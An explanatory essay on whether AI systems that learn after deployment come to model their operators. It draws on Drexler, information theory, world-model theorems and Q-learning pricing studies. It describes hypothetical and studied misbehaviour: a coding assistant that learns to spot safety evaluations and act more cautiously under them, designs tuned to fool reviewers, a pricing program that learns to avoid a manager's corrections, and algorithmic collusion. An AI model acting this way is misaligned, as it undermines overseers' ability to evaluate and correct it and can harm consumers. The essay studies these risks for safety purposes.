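# Does learning after deployment broaden what a specialised AI system knows?

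## Narrow knowledge and learning after release

A specialised AI system does one kind of work, such as setting prices, completing code or checking machine parts for defects. According to some arguments in AI safety, specialisation offers protection because a system that knows little outside its field also knows little about its operators (the people who run, oversee or correct it), and so is poorly equipped to predict or deceive them or get round their controls. These arguments use a premise from Eric Drexler, a researcher who has written at length on AI safety, that a system does not have information that is absent from its data.

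The argument is simplest for a frozen system, one whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) do not change after release. Many systems keep learning. Deployment-time continual learning means changing a system's parameters or stored memory with data it gathers while people use it. These data often come from operators or from users, who only use the system. In some workplaces, operators and users may be the same people. A system's world model is whatever inside it lets it predict how its surroundings will respond, and its operator model is the part that predicts what operators will do. The question is whether learning during use builds an operator model in a system that had none.

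### What "narrow" can mean

People call a system narrow because it knows little, does only one thing well, or can take only a few kinds of action. The safety argument depends on the first of these, how much the system knows. A system has narrow knowledge if its parameters and memory hold little usable information outside a stated domain. A system with limited skills or permissions may still know a lot outside that domain.

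A language model for legal work can have narrow skills and actions but broad knowledge. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies make industrial models by taking a general model and tuning it further on material from one field. On most tasks within a field, the tuned models beat the general ones. One of the paper's examples is LegalOne-8B, a model for law, which is therefore specialised in skill. If a law firm put it behind a form that returned only a marked-up contract, its actions would be narrow too. Its knowledge would probably stay broad, because it began as a general model and training on legal text isn't meant to remove what it had already learned about offices, managers and human motives.

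A system can also become able to do more without knowing more. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which joins a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw that nobody had yet reported. Adding a debugger changes what such a system can do without changing the model's parameters. So neither a system's permissions nor its test scores are enough to establish what it knows.

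### How a system learns in use

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts continual learning methods by when the learning happens, how an update comes about, and whether the result is stored in the model's parameters or in the "harness" around the model, which includes its memory and skill library. Where the result is stored matters for knowledge narrowness because it determines whether anyone can read what the system has learned.

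AI systems are usually updated by periodic retraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers may collect feedback from live use, but they use it to train a new version, which they test before releasing. When there is a lot of new data, the most common strategy has been to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, according to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). Knowledge from live data still reaches the system this way, but only when a new version is released. The system stays fixed between releases, so it can be examined.

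In online updating, the system adjusts itself on each new example or small batch. AI Engineer's *continual learning* distinguishes this from learning in periodic batches. The Oxford group imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights (parameters) change whenever a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion. After six months, its weights differ from those the evaluators tested.

CodeBot also illustrates reinforcement learning from user reactions, in which training makes outputs more likely if users reacted well to them and less likely otherwise. Datawizz (2026), a company that sells tools for this, turns support staff's edits to suggested replies into preference signals and treats a reopened ticket as a bad outcome. Reactions contain information about people even where the text does not. In one CodeBot scenario, users push back when the assistant refuses a request, most of them turn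 out to have legitimate reasons, and the assistant learns to refuse less. In another, it learns to recognise phrasings that mark a safety evaluation and behaves more cautiously when it meets them. Both scenarios are thought experiments without measurements. Still, a coding assistant that could recognise an evaluation would have learned part of an operator model, even though nobody intended to teach it about evaluators.

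External memory consists of records that a system can write and consult later without changing its weights. *When Memories Get Good* likens these records to the summaries that a model writes when it reaches the end of its context window, the limited text it can process at once, because both pass compressed information to a future instance of the model. A stored note on a supervisor's habits can be as usable as the same fact in the weights, so memory should count when judging what a system knows, even though the Oxford group excludes it from continual learning because the weights stay the same. The group is still right that people can delete a document but have no reliable way yet to remove a learned pattern from the weights.

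Methods for learning after deployment are not always interchangeable. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared prompt-based methods, supervised training and reinforcement learning on the same sequence of changing tasks. The prompt-based methods, which rewrite a model's instructions and leave its weights alone, fitted each new stage quickly but then did worse on later ones. Online reinforcement learning adapted best when facts changed, though noisy reward signals disrupted it. A developer who keeps all new knowledge in deletable notes may therefore sacrifice performance.

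### Four conditions, and a camera

A pricing algorithm, a phone keyboard and a hospital risk score can be compared using four conditions, which come from no published source and are only a convenience. For a learning system to gain and keep a piece of knowledge, the data must contain it, the system must be able to represent it, the training objective (the score that training is meant to improve) must reward it, and later updates must not erase it.

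A camera that inspects factory parts is a simple example. MVTec (2025), a German maker of machine-vision software, sells a feature for retraining factory image classifiers. It typically needs only five to ten pictures and an ordinary processor, so it suits devices such as smart cameras. Suppose a factory mounts one of these cameras over a line of metal castings to sort them into sound and cracked, and occasionally retrains it on pictures from the line. The camera also photographs hands, sleeves and sometimes a face.

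The data contain information about staff from the first day, such as who stands at the line and that the senior inspector wears an orange glove, but the classifier may not be able to represent all of it. An image network can easily respond to an orange patch at the edge of the frame. It can hardly represent that the inspector grows careless before lunch, because it processes one picture at a time and outputs one of two labels.

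The training objective rewards only the correct label, so an orange glove that appears equally often over sound and cracked castings gains no lasting weight. But if the inspector lifts out doubtful castings by hand, the glove appears mostly in pictures of cracked parts. It then helps to predict the label, and training strengthens the link between the two. The system has learned a little about what an operator does because that information helped it find cracks. Retraining on ten pictures or fewer makes such accidental learning more likely, because so small a sample may contain no counterexample.

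A month later a mechanical arm takes over the lifting, so new pictures of cracked castings show no glove. Further updates may gradually erase the association between gloves and cracks, or they may not. MVTec says that a network retrained with its method still recognises what it originally learned, but its announcement gives no test figures. If the claim is right, the method could preserve the association with gloves along with the knowledge of cracks.

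This is only a correlation in one scene, which is far from a model of the inspector's intentions. The factory could have prevented it by cropping the pictures. It could also look for the correlation with a knowledge probe, which tests whether a system holds a given piece of information. Here the probe would be a small second classifier that reads the camera's internal state and tries to tell whether a glove was in view. If the probe succeeded, it would show that the camera represents the glove, but the factory would need a further check, such as painting the glove out of a picture, to learn whether the glove affects the verdict.

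If the camera saved its pictures in an external memory for later lookup, a storage rule would determine what it kept, instead of the training objective. The memory would then include every face in those pictures, whether or not it helped detect cracks.

### Why more learning need not mean more knowledge

A neural network stores what it has learned in shared parameters. An update changes those parameters to lower the error on the new data, and nothing in that calculation protects older abilities. Researchers call the resulting collapse catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in toy models more than 35 years ago, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts, and it persists in large language models. In an interview with inVISION, a machine-vision specialist described the same problem in factories, where retrained classifiers could sort the new images but no longer the old ones.

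In Hou and colleagues' formal definition of the problem, tasks arrive in order, each with its own data and its own loss, a measure of error. At step *k* the learner should keep the total expected loss over tasks 1 to *k* low, although it has only limited access to data from the earlier tasks. Engineers respond by replaying some old examples, penalising changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, steering updates away from directions that interfere with old tasks, or giving each task its own parameters.

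Results for language models are mixed. Luo and colleagues, in a study surveyed by Hou and colleagues, found that domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning went on, with larger declines in larger models within a range of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, replayed a small store of the original text and raised the learning rate again for each new body of text. Their models, the largest with 10 billion parameters, learned the new material with a nearly negligible decline on the old. Zheng and colleagues found that part of the measured forgetting is spurious. The model loses its alignment to the task, which further training can restore, but keeps the underlying knowledge, so it may fail questions about things it still knows.

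This makes forgetting a poor safeguard, and it is also indiscriminate. The Oxford group points out that a model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. On TRACE, a benchmark in Hou and colleagues' survey, training on a sequence of new tasks eroded safety alignment along with general ability. A system could therefore stop refusing harmful requests but keep what it had learned about its operators.

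Loss of plasticity is a different failure, in which a network loses the ability to learn anything new. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. They built a long series of two-way classification tasks, such as cats against houses, from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each task the network trained on 1,200 pictures and was tested on 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, so any fall in scores had to come from the network. On early tasks the networks got up to 88 per cent right. By the 2,000th they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers for building features, and some did worse. Many of their units had become dormant or too similar to one another.

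The same thing happened in an environment that never changed. A simulated ant-like robot, learning to walk with a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, improved for about 3 million training steps before its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed every episode.

Dohare and colleagues also found a remedy, continual backpropagation, which keeps a running usefulness score for each unit. The new score is 0.99 times the old score plus 0.01 times the product of the size of the unit's output and the summed size of its outgoing weights. Occasionally, the method gives the lowest-scoring unit new random input weights. In one experiment, resetting about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates was enough to remove the loss of learning ability.

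In later work on the cause, *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues report that before a network fails on a new task, the error surface on which it starts has lost its meaningful directions of curvature, which makes gradient descent ineffective. It is less certain how far any of this applies to large language models. Dohare and colleagues lacked the resources for a systematic test on them, and noted that a small number of tasks may cause no loss. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless list eroding plasticity among the main long-term problems of industrial language models. Researchers have also proposed remedies for forgetting. One, described in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, is Google's Nested Learning, in which some parts of a network change quickly and others hardly at all. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect quoted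 in the article, says that the results do not resolve the problem.

Both defects limit what a system learns in use. Developers are trying hard to remove them, so a safety argument that relied on either defect would weaken as they made progress.

### Practice in 2026

General-purpose chat models do not change their weights from conversations. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no laboratory had released a general model that updates itself through everyday use, and in June 2026 Goemans and colleagues still called the current generation largely static. Some people had expected faster progress. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

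Forgetting is only part of the reason for the delay. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main obstacle is loss of certification, because a released model's benchmark reports, red-team reviews and outside sign-offs all apply to one exact set of weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* adds that companies want answers on privacy, poisoned data and rollback before they let a deployed model routinely change itself.

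These general systems gain memory instead. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, takes notes on users' preferences and feedback. Meta's Muse Wonder carries information between conversations through a feature called Active Memory, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta unveils Muse Wonder AI models for complex professional tasks*. Such memory mostly holds information about people.

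Updates to a model's weights are more common among specialised systems, the kind that the argument from narrowness concerns. Recommender systems and pricing algorithms have learned from live data for years. Wilf-Townsend notes that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates its Tab model several times a day. Trajectory, a start-up, retrains open models on feedback from its clients' live applications. According to Inc. Russia, those clients include Harvey, which uses Trajectory for contract analysis, and Rogo, which uses it for valuing businesses. Trajectory's founders stress that people stay in control of the training. Datawizz calls its product Continuous Learning, but it checks each update against real traffic before release and describes "continuous" as a setting that customers can adjust, so the product is closer to frequent periodic retraining.

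Another design uses two models. According to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), the company leaves the large general model unchanged and adds a second that continuously learns an organisation's workflows, how it makes decisions and its employees' undocumented expertise. The second model uses what it has learned to refine each prompt before the large model receives it. The company has yet to show how well this works. If it does work, the system as a whole would contain a good deal of information about the staff, but none of it would be in the large model's weights.

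## The argument that bounded data bound knowledge

Keeping information about staff out of one part of a system helps only if that part can't infer it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that, within limits, it can't. The main claim of his report, written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is that many separate AI services could together do whatever people might want from a single all-purpose agent. The argument about information is a small part of that case, but the safety argument from narrowness relies on it.

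### From missing data to missing abilities

Drexler starts from the claim that information absent from a system's inputs, "in both training and use", will also be absent from its algorithms, its internal state and its outputs. People can apply this without understanding how a neural network works, as long as they know what went into it. He allows that a system can infer some things it wasn't given, but one that knew physics and no language could never reconstruct a Wikipedia article. The claim also covers systems with several parts, since a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, whatever code the components use to communicate.

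He then argues that optimisation removes abilities that a task doesn't need. Just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers, an efficient translation system won't plan routes for vehicles. Spare abilities take up memory and computing time, and training that penalises the use of both will remove them. For this to hold, Drexler says, the task must have bounds in space, time and scope, and the objective must penalise resource use and effects outside the task. Developers who want a leaner system can set the penalty for computing higher than its actual cost.

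This reasoning rules out only knowledge that takes many resources or doesn't help with the task. Recognising the inspector's orange glove took few resources, and it helped the factory camera find cracks. If operators' actions affect a system's score, optimisation will favour a model of those actions.

The last part of the argument is that learning can be separated from performing. Drexler imagines a human expert who still solves hard problems after a drug stops them from forming long-term memories. In AI this separation is standard practice, and each released version can be "a fixed, stable software object". He favours periodic retraining on data pooled from many copies of a system. So his argument allows for learning from live data, provided that someone can examine each version before it starts work, but online updating leaves no time for that.

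### Limits on what a system takes in and keeps

Drexler lists six ways to constrain a system from outside, none of which requires insight into its internal representations. The first two columns below give his measures and their purposes, and the third covers what happens to each measure when the system learns in use.

| Measure | Purpose | If the system learns in use |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge metering | Bounds the scope of the information a system receives | The meter has to cover live data as well as the original training set |
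| Model distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) | Bounds the quantity of information | The size limit remains, but new knowledge can displace old |
| Checkpoint and restart | Controls how long the system retains information | A restart removes everything learned since the checkpoint, including useful things |
| Focused curricula | Train specialists for particular tasks | Live data reflect what users and operators do, which no curriculum controls |
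| Composition of specialists | Handles complex tasks without one broad component | Each specialist needs its own checks, because it can pass on what it learns |
| Optimisation as a constraint | Discourages spending on off-task abilities | Rewards drawn from people's reactions can make knowledge of people part of the task |

Drexler also describes ways to monitor a system. Developers can probe it for particular knowledge, and if the probe finds nothing, the system probably lacks that knowledge, provided that it isn't hiding it. They can also watch which outside services the system calls. A system that organises food production would have good reason to use services for food preparation, but a request about synthesising neurotoxins should trigger a warning. Drexler doesn't claim that any of these measures is necessary or sufficient, and he leaves the choice among them to experience.

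Drexler also does not think that a system has to be ignorant to be safe. A good machine translator needs to know about human motives, cultural references, sport and technical subjects, and developers have strong incentives to add more. It still only turns one string of text into another. Drexler describes a Google system that translated in both directions between 12 pairs of languages with no more parameters than a model for a single pair. In Google's multilingual systems, sentences with the same meaning had similar internal representations whatever their language. He expects specialist modules to share training material where their subjects overlap. For example, a module for the history of chemistry would benefit from material on chemistry. The boundaries between the modules' knowledge would then be soft, and developers would draw them for efficiency.

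Drexler even proposes that developers build broad models of human approval from news, fiction, legal codes and other records of how people react to events, and then use these models to constrain other systems. He thinks the danger depends on how such understanding is used. If autonomous corporations used similar understanding to maximise profit without constraint, it "could engender enormous risks". Restricting knowledge is therefore one of several safeguards in his report, and a safety case that relies on it alone is more exposed to whatever a system learns from live data.

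### A ceiling that can rise

Information theory can express Drexler's first step as an inequality. Let F be a fact that the system isn't supposed to hold, D₀ the original training data, and D₁ to Dₜ the batches of live data up to update t. Let θₜ stand for the system's parameters and stored memory after that update. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Entropy, written H(F), is the whole uncertainty about F before anyone looks at the data. Then

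I(F; θₜ) ≤ I(F; D₀, D₁, …, Dₜ) ≤ H(F)

The first part holds because no computation on the data can add information about F that the data lack, a result known as the data processing inequality. The second part follows because nothing can hold more information about F than F contains. The "data" here must include everything through which F could have influenced the system, such as labels, the training objective and the choices of engineers who know F.

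When a new batch arrives, the middle term changes as follows:

I(F; D₀, …, Dₜ) = I(F; D₀, …, Dₜ₋₁) + I(F; Dₜ | D₀, …, Dₜ₋₁)

The last term is what the new batch adds beyond the earlier data. It is never negative, so each batch either raises the ceiling or leaves it unchanged. For a frozen system, the ceiling on the parameters stays where it was at release. For a system that keeps learning, restarting from a checkpoint brings the ceiling back down, but only if the developers also wipe the external memory and don't train on the same live data again.

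If a million records each carry 0.001 bits about F, and are independent of one another once F is known, together they carry at most the sum of those amounts, or 1,000 bits. Without that independence, the total can exceed the sum. For example, an encrypted message and its key may each reveal nothing about the original text alone, but together they reveal all of it.

Suppose one of two inspectors, equally likely, runs the factory line all year. A clue that points to the right inspector about 51.9 per cent of the time is little better than a coin toss, and carries roughly 0.001 bits. F is a single yes-or-no fact here, so the most that can be learned about it from a million such clues is 1 bit, not 1,000. A million clues are enough to identify the inspector, because the right ones outnumber the wrong ones by about 37,000, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 1,000.

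Now suppose the factory picks the inspector by coin toss for each of 1,000 shifts, and each shift produces 1,000 time-stamped clues. The full rota contains 1,000 bits, and the ceiling is also 1,000 bits. But a learner that goes with the majority of a shift's clues identifies the right inspector only about 88 per cent of the time. Even an ideal learner would gain about 600 of the 1,000 bits, because clues about the same shift partly repeat one another.

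A real camera might end up with no information about the rota. It may have no clock, its objective may not reward learning the rota, or later updates may erase what it learned. The inequality only sets an upper limit on the system's information. If that limit rises, the original guarantee no longer holds, but the system hasn't necessarily learned more. The limit also counts information that the system holds in a form it can't use, while knowledge narrowness concerns usable information.

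In practice, the ceiling is hard to calculate for a large stream of data, because doing so requires knowing every way F affects the data. The inequality is most useful where a channel is very small or where F clearly can't affect the data.

### Facts that give one another away

In *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, considers an AI that doesn't model some particular part of reality, or models it only crudely. He said then that nobody had investigated how to build a stable version. His main objection is that most facts are linked to many others. Suppose an AI is very good at predicting everything except what is in your basement. The basement's contents affect things outside it, such as the electricity bill. Under pressure to predict those things well, the AI might construct something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but did the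 same job.

This objection doesn't contradict the inequality. If the electricity bill depends on what is in the basement, then data about the bill carry information about the basement, so the upper bound on knowledge of the basement was already above zero. The objection does undermine the usual way of excluding a subject, which is to delete the records that mention it by name. In experiments, language models have inferred withheld facts, so the problem is more than hypothetical.

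In his other example, Yudkowsky asks how anyone could build a very good mathematician that never knew whether 333 is a prime number. It would have to ignore the rule of casting out nines, since the digits of 333 add up to 9, which makes the number divisible by 9. It would also have trouble if asked to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). Here the data needn't contain the fact, because it follows from arithmetic that the system already has. The entropy of such a fact is zero, so the inequality places no useful limit on it. To keep a system from knowing a conclusion, one would have to keep it from the premises or from the reasoning. For example, a system given the shift rules and the staff list may be able to work out the rota.

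Yudkowsky concedes that the exclusion may not have to be perfect, since something short of total ignorance might be enough for the practical purpose people have in mind. They could also accept some loss of accuracy elsewhere. His main example is the "behaviorist genie", an AI that carries out the tasks people give it but models human minds only with a tightly restricted class of models. The restriction is meant to prevent problems such as the AI manipulating its programmers.

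Such a system might still be excellent at materials and machines, but it would be poor at anything that depends on understanding what people mean or want, including some AI safety work. It would also need supervision for as long as it kept learning. If people had to approve each new kind of model of human behaviour that it built, they could handle one request a week but not one a second.

### Leaving people out of the model

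In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that safety researchers should put more effort into AI that doesn't model people. They discuss highly capable general AI, but several of their reasons also apply to an operator model in a specialised system.

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its designs look good to reviewers. If the AI knows a lot about transport and little about people, the reviewers' approval is fair evidence that the designs are good. If it also has a model of what reviewers approve of, it may have found a design that merely looks good, which can be easier to produce. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers. As the score rises, it becomes a poorer guide to how well the student knows the subject. In their terms, human modelling increases the mutual information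 between a system's outputs and the judgement people use to audit them, so the audit is less independent.

They admit that the problem exists even without human models. If reviewers reject flawed designs and engineers then adjust the system, the process slowly favours designs that fool the reviewers. They consider this pressure weaker because it acts less often and from outside the system's own optimisation. Learning from reviewers' reactions during use removes that difference, because when an assistant updates its weights after every acceptance or rejection, the review becomes part of its training loop.

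Their second reason is that a system with a bug in its code or objective is likely to do more harm if it knows a lot about people, because that knowledge would help it find the mistakes people make and the loopholes they overlook. They also worry that detailed simulations of people might be capable of suffering, and that predicting agents might produce unintended agents inside the system, though they think this last risk adds little.

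Kumar and Garrabrant also explain why human models are hard to avoid. People are a convenient source of information about which behaviour is useful, and explicit descriptions of a task usually leave out things that people care about. A city's transit system is for people, so even a plain description of the problem contains information about them. Abstract puzzles also contain some information about their designers.

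Another reply is that a system learns about its overseers from oversight itself, and how much it learns depends on what they assess. If a system solves equations and a program checks the answers, the feedback contains almost no information about people. If reviewers also comment on how the system reached its answers, their corrections reflect what they notice, what they value and where they lose patience. Such comments could multiply the information about people that a physics system receives, but they would add little in sales or marketing, where the task already provides so much.

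A system that nobody corrects may learn to do the wrong thing without anyone noticing. People who expect oversight to work well are therefore more willing to accept the human modelling that comes with it. Sceptics reply that inspectors might learn to distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but would find it harder to distinguish helpful reasoning about people from manipulation, because both use the same knowledge.

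If reviewers can only accept or reject, each verdict gives the system at most one bit of information about anything, including the reviewers. Ten thousand verdicts give it at most 10,000 bits, and probably far fewer about any one person. Written comments can carry much more. A developer who wanted oversight without the system forming a detailed model of its operators could therefore restrict feedback to verdicts, though the system would learn its task more slowly.

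### What capable agents must contain

Data limit what a system can know, while recent theorems show what it must know to perform well.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider a system that makes one decision and receives a score, such as an image classifier whose decision is the label. They assume that the decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that affect the score, and that at least some changes in the environment call for a different policy. The system must cope with a very large set of changes, including every local change to every variable in the environment, such as a shift in the position of an object in a picture, and every random mixture of such changes. It knows which change has occurred but can't retrain.

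If a system chooses optimally under all these changes, then for almost all such tasks its choices determine the causal network behind the score, including the probabilities. Richens and Everitt prove this by querying the system with different mixtures of changes and finding the mixtures at which its best decision switches. Those switching points identify which variables cause which, and how strongly. If the system falls slightly short of the best possible score, its choices yield an approximate network that may miss weak causal links. For small shortfalls, the errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions after a change.

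The network covers only variables that affect the score, directly or through others. It includes operators if their behaviour helps cause what the system has to predict, as when [clinicians' actions shape the outcomes a hospital model predicts](). Richens and Everitt add that a system can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, which agrees with Drexler. So if developers keep data about operators out of training, the system may fail when operators change their behaviour in ways that affect its score.

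*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents that act over many steps. One of its examples is a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine through a fixed sequence of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to weigh the difficulty of the repair against the chance of finding an engineer, so it also needs to predict a person's whereabouts.

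Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions available and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It must be able to pursue every goal made up of at most n sub-goals in sequence, with n greater than 1, and also either-or combinations of such goals. Its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another given state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ such that

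|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of one half, a perfect agent must encode the probability to within 0.1 when n = 51, and to within 0.01 when n = 5,001. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible must still encode it to within 0.14 at n = 51, so even a fairly unreliable agent needs an accurate model for long goals.

For rare events, the margin can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.001, the margin for a perfect agent at n = 51 is about 0.006, so the agent could be wholly unaware of the event. Some of the operator behaviour that matters most for safety, such as shutting a system down, may be this rare, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent can predict it.

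To recover the probabilities, Richens and colleagues give the agent either-or goals and observe which option it pursues. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, describes a version in which the agent first bets on whether an action will produce a certain result at most k times in n attempts, or more often. The value of k at which the agent changes its bet reveals the probability it acts on.

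In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely on some goals. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Later work weakens the assumptions. Nayebi requires only that an agent does well on average over a set of test goals, and allows it to choose at random. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings needs memory that distinguishes between past events with different consequences for the tests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) requires an agent to master only combinations of two sub-goals.

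All these results concern information that someone could recover from an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. The assumption of fixed probabilities also fits operators badly, because they may change what they do in response to the system.

### A system with one short task

Specialised systems often have a single task that ends immediately. Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem for agents whose goals must be met right after their first action. They construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the environment's probabilities are, so nobody could recover even a partial world model from its behaviour. Nayebi likewise finds that goals with a single attempt don't require accurate world modelling, and adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its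 goals never test.

The factory camera sorts one picture at a time, so the results for multi-step agents don't apply to it. The 2024 theorem could apply, since classification is a single decision, but only if the camera had to stay accurate after every possible change without retraining. A factory that retrains its camera whenever the lighting or the castings change doesn't need this. The camera can relearn a few surface patterns each time and never acquire a causal model of the production line. Learning after deployment can therefore let a system stay narrow, because it replaces some of the general knowledge that a frozen system would need to cope with change.

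The theorems show that a short task doesn't require a world model, but they don't show that a specialised system won't acquire one. The live data may still carry information about operators, and the objective may still reward learning it. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent with long-term goals will need some online learning in domains too complex to model in advance, which would give its developers a reason to keep updates switched on.

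The length of a task depends on the training objective as well as on the output. If a program sets one price every hour and training credits each price only with that hour's profit, the program isn't rewarded for predicting how the price will affect later hours. If training instead credits each price with profit over the following weeks, predicting how customers and competitors will respond becomes useful. The program still has only one goal, so the theorems don't guarantee that it has a full world model, but its objective now rewards having part of one.

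## Pricing algorithms that learn from live markets

Economists have studied in detail a seller of this kind, whose training credits each price with the profit of many later periods. Hotels and airlines have used pricing software for decades, but older programs followed rules that people wrote, while newer ones try out prices and learn from the results. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether competing programs in a simulated market would learn to keep prices high without an agreement between their owners. The programs stored what they learned in tables of fixed size, so it is possible to count how much they could store.

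### How a table learns to set prices

The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which action pays best in which situation. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action. Each entry estimates the total profit that will follow from taking that action in that state, with later profit counting for less than immediate profit. In most periods the program takes the action with the highest entry in the current row. It then corrects the one entry it used:

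new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit now + δ × highest entry in the next state's row)

The learning rate α sets how far a single result moves the entry, and the discount factor δ sets how much the future counts. In the main experiment, they were 0.15 and 0.95. The program sometimes chooses at random, because it can't improve an entry it never tries. All its choices are random at first, and the random share then shrinks towards zero.

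*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) analyses a simplified market with only two prices, which shows what the correction does. The lower price, 1.47, is the competitive price, which two sellers would charge if each maximised only its current profit. The higher, 1.93, is the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit. Each seller earns 0.3375 a period if both charge the higher price and 0.2229 if both charge the lower. If only one seller cuts its price, it earns 0.3679.

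Suppose both prices are high. The entry for keeping the price high is 6.75, the value of earning 0.3375 in every period at this discount factor, and the entry for cutting it is 6.76. The program therefore cuts its price and earns 0.3679, but the best entry in the next row is only 6.50, because the rival usually responds by cutting too. The entry for cutting becomes 0.85 × 6.76 + 0.15 × (0.3679 + 0.95 × 6.50), or about 6.73. This is below 6.75, so the next time both prices are high, the program keeps its price high.

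In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, two programs each chose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The state was the pair of prices charged in the previous period. With 15 × 15 = 225 states and 15 possible prices in each, each program had 3,375 entries.

Stored as ordinary 64-bit numbers, these entries take up 27 kilobytes. The finished pricing strategy, one of 15 prices for each of 225 states, fits in about 880 bits. Each new batch of data raises one limit on what the program can know, but the size of the table sets a second limit that stays the same however long the market runs. Each update also adds very little information, since it uses only the two prices and the program's own profit.

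### A forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive level and 100 per cent is full monopoly. They ran each of 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings 1,000 times. Average profit on this scale was between 70 and 90 per cent, and in the main experiment it was 85 per cent.

Programs may charge high prices only because they haven't discovered that a lower price would earn more. To test whether the programs were responding to each other, the researchers waited until prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and then let both continue as they had learned. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13 per cent in the next period, to roughly 1.54. The first program, free to set its own price again, also kept it low. In most cases prices returned to their original level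 after five to seven periods. The cut reduced the discounted profit of the seller that made it in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 per cent.

The researchers also removed the conditions this behaviour needs. Programs with no memory of past prices earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, so that later profit hardly counted, the gain dropped from 85 to 16 per cent. The response to a rival therefore depended on both the training objective and a state that included past prices.

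### A response without a description

The program "punishes" a rival's price cut only in the sense that the cut moves it to a different row of its table, where the price with the highest entry is a low one. Nothing in the table marks the rival's price as the choice of another seller with aims of its own. The update rule treats that price as it would any other variable, such as the day's temperature.

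The table's contents are also specific to one rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners that had learned in other runs, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. The programs adapted in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken, though to a somewhat lower gain. In a later note, *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues discuss a finding by Epivent and Lambin that the programs punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it. Calvano and colleagues find this puzzling, and remark that the programs have no analytical understanding of their strategic environment.

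In the terms used for operator models, the table contains a small part of a world model, because its entries depend on how one rival reacts. They could also come to depend on an operator. Suppose a manager resets any price above 1.85 to 1.50. The entries for the higher prices would come to reflect the profit at 1.50, and the program would tend to settle at or below 1.85. It would then avoid the manager's corrections without representing a manager. So using a table can rule out a rich operator model, such as one that could predict when the manager is tired, but the program can still learn to respond to an operator whose actions change the profit.

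### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effects of pricing software in a real market. The software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. The researchers therefore looked for sudden, lasting changes (structural breaks) in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its prices. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software spread.

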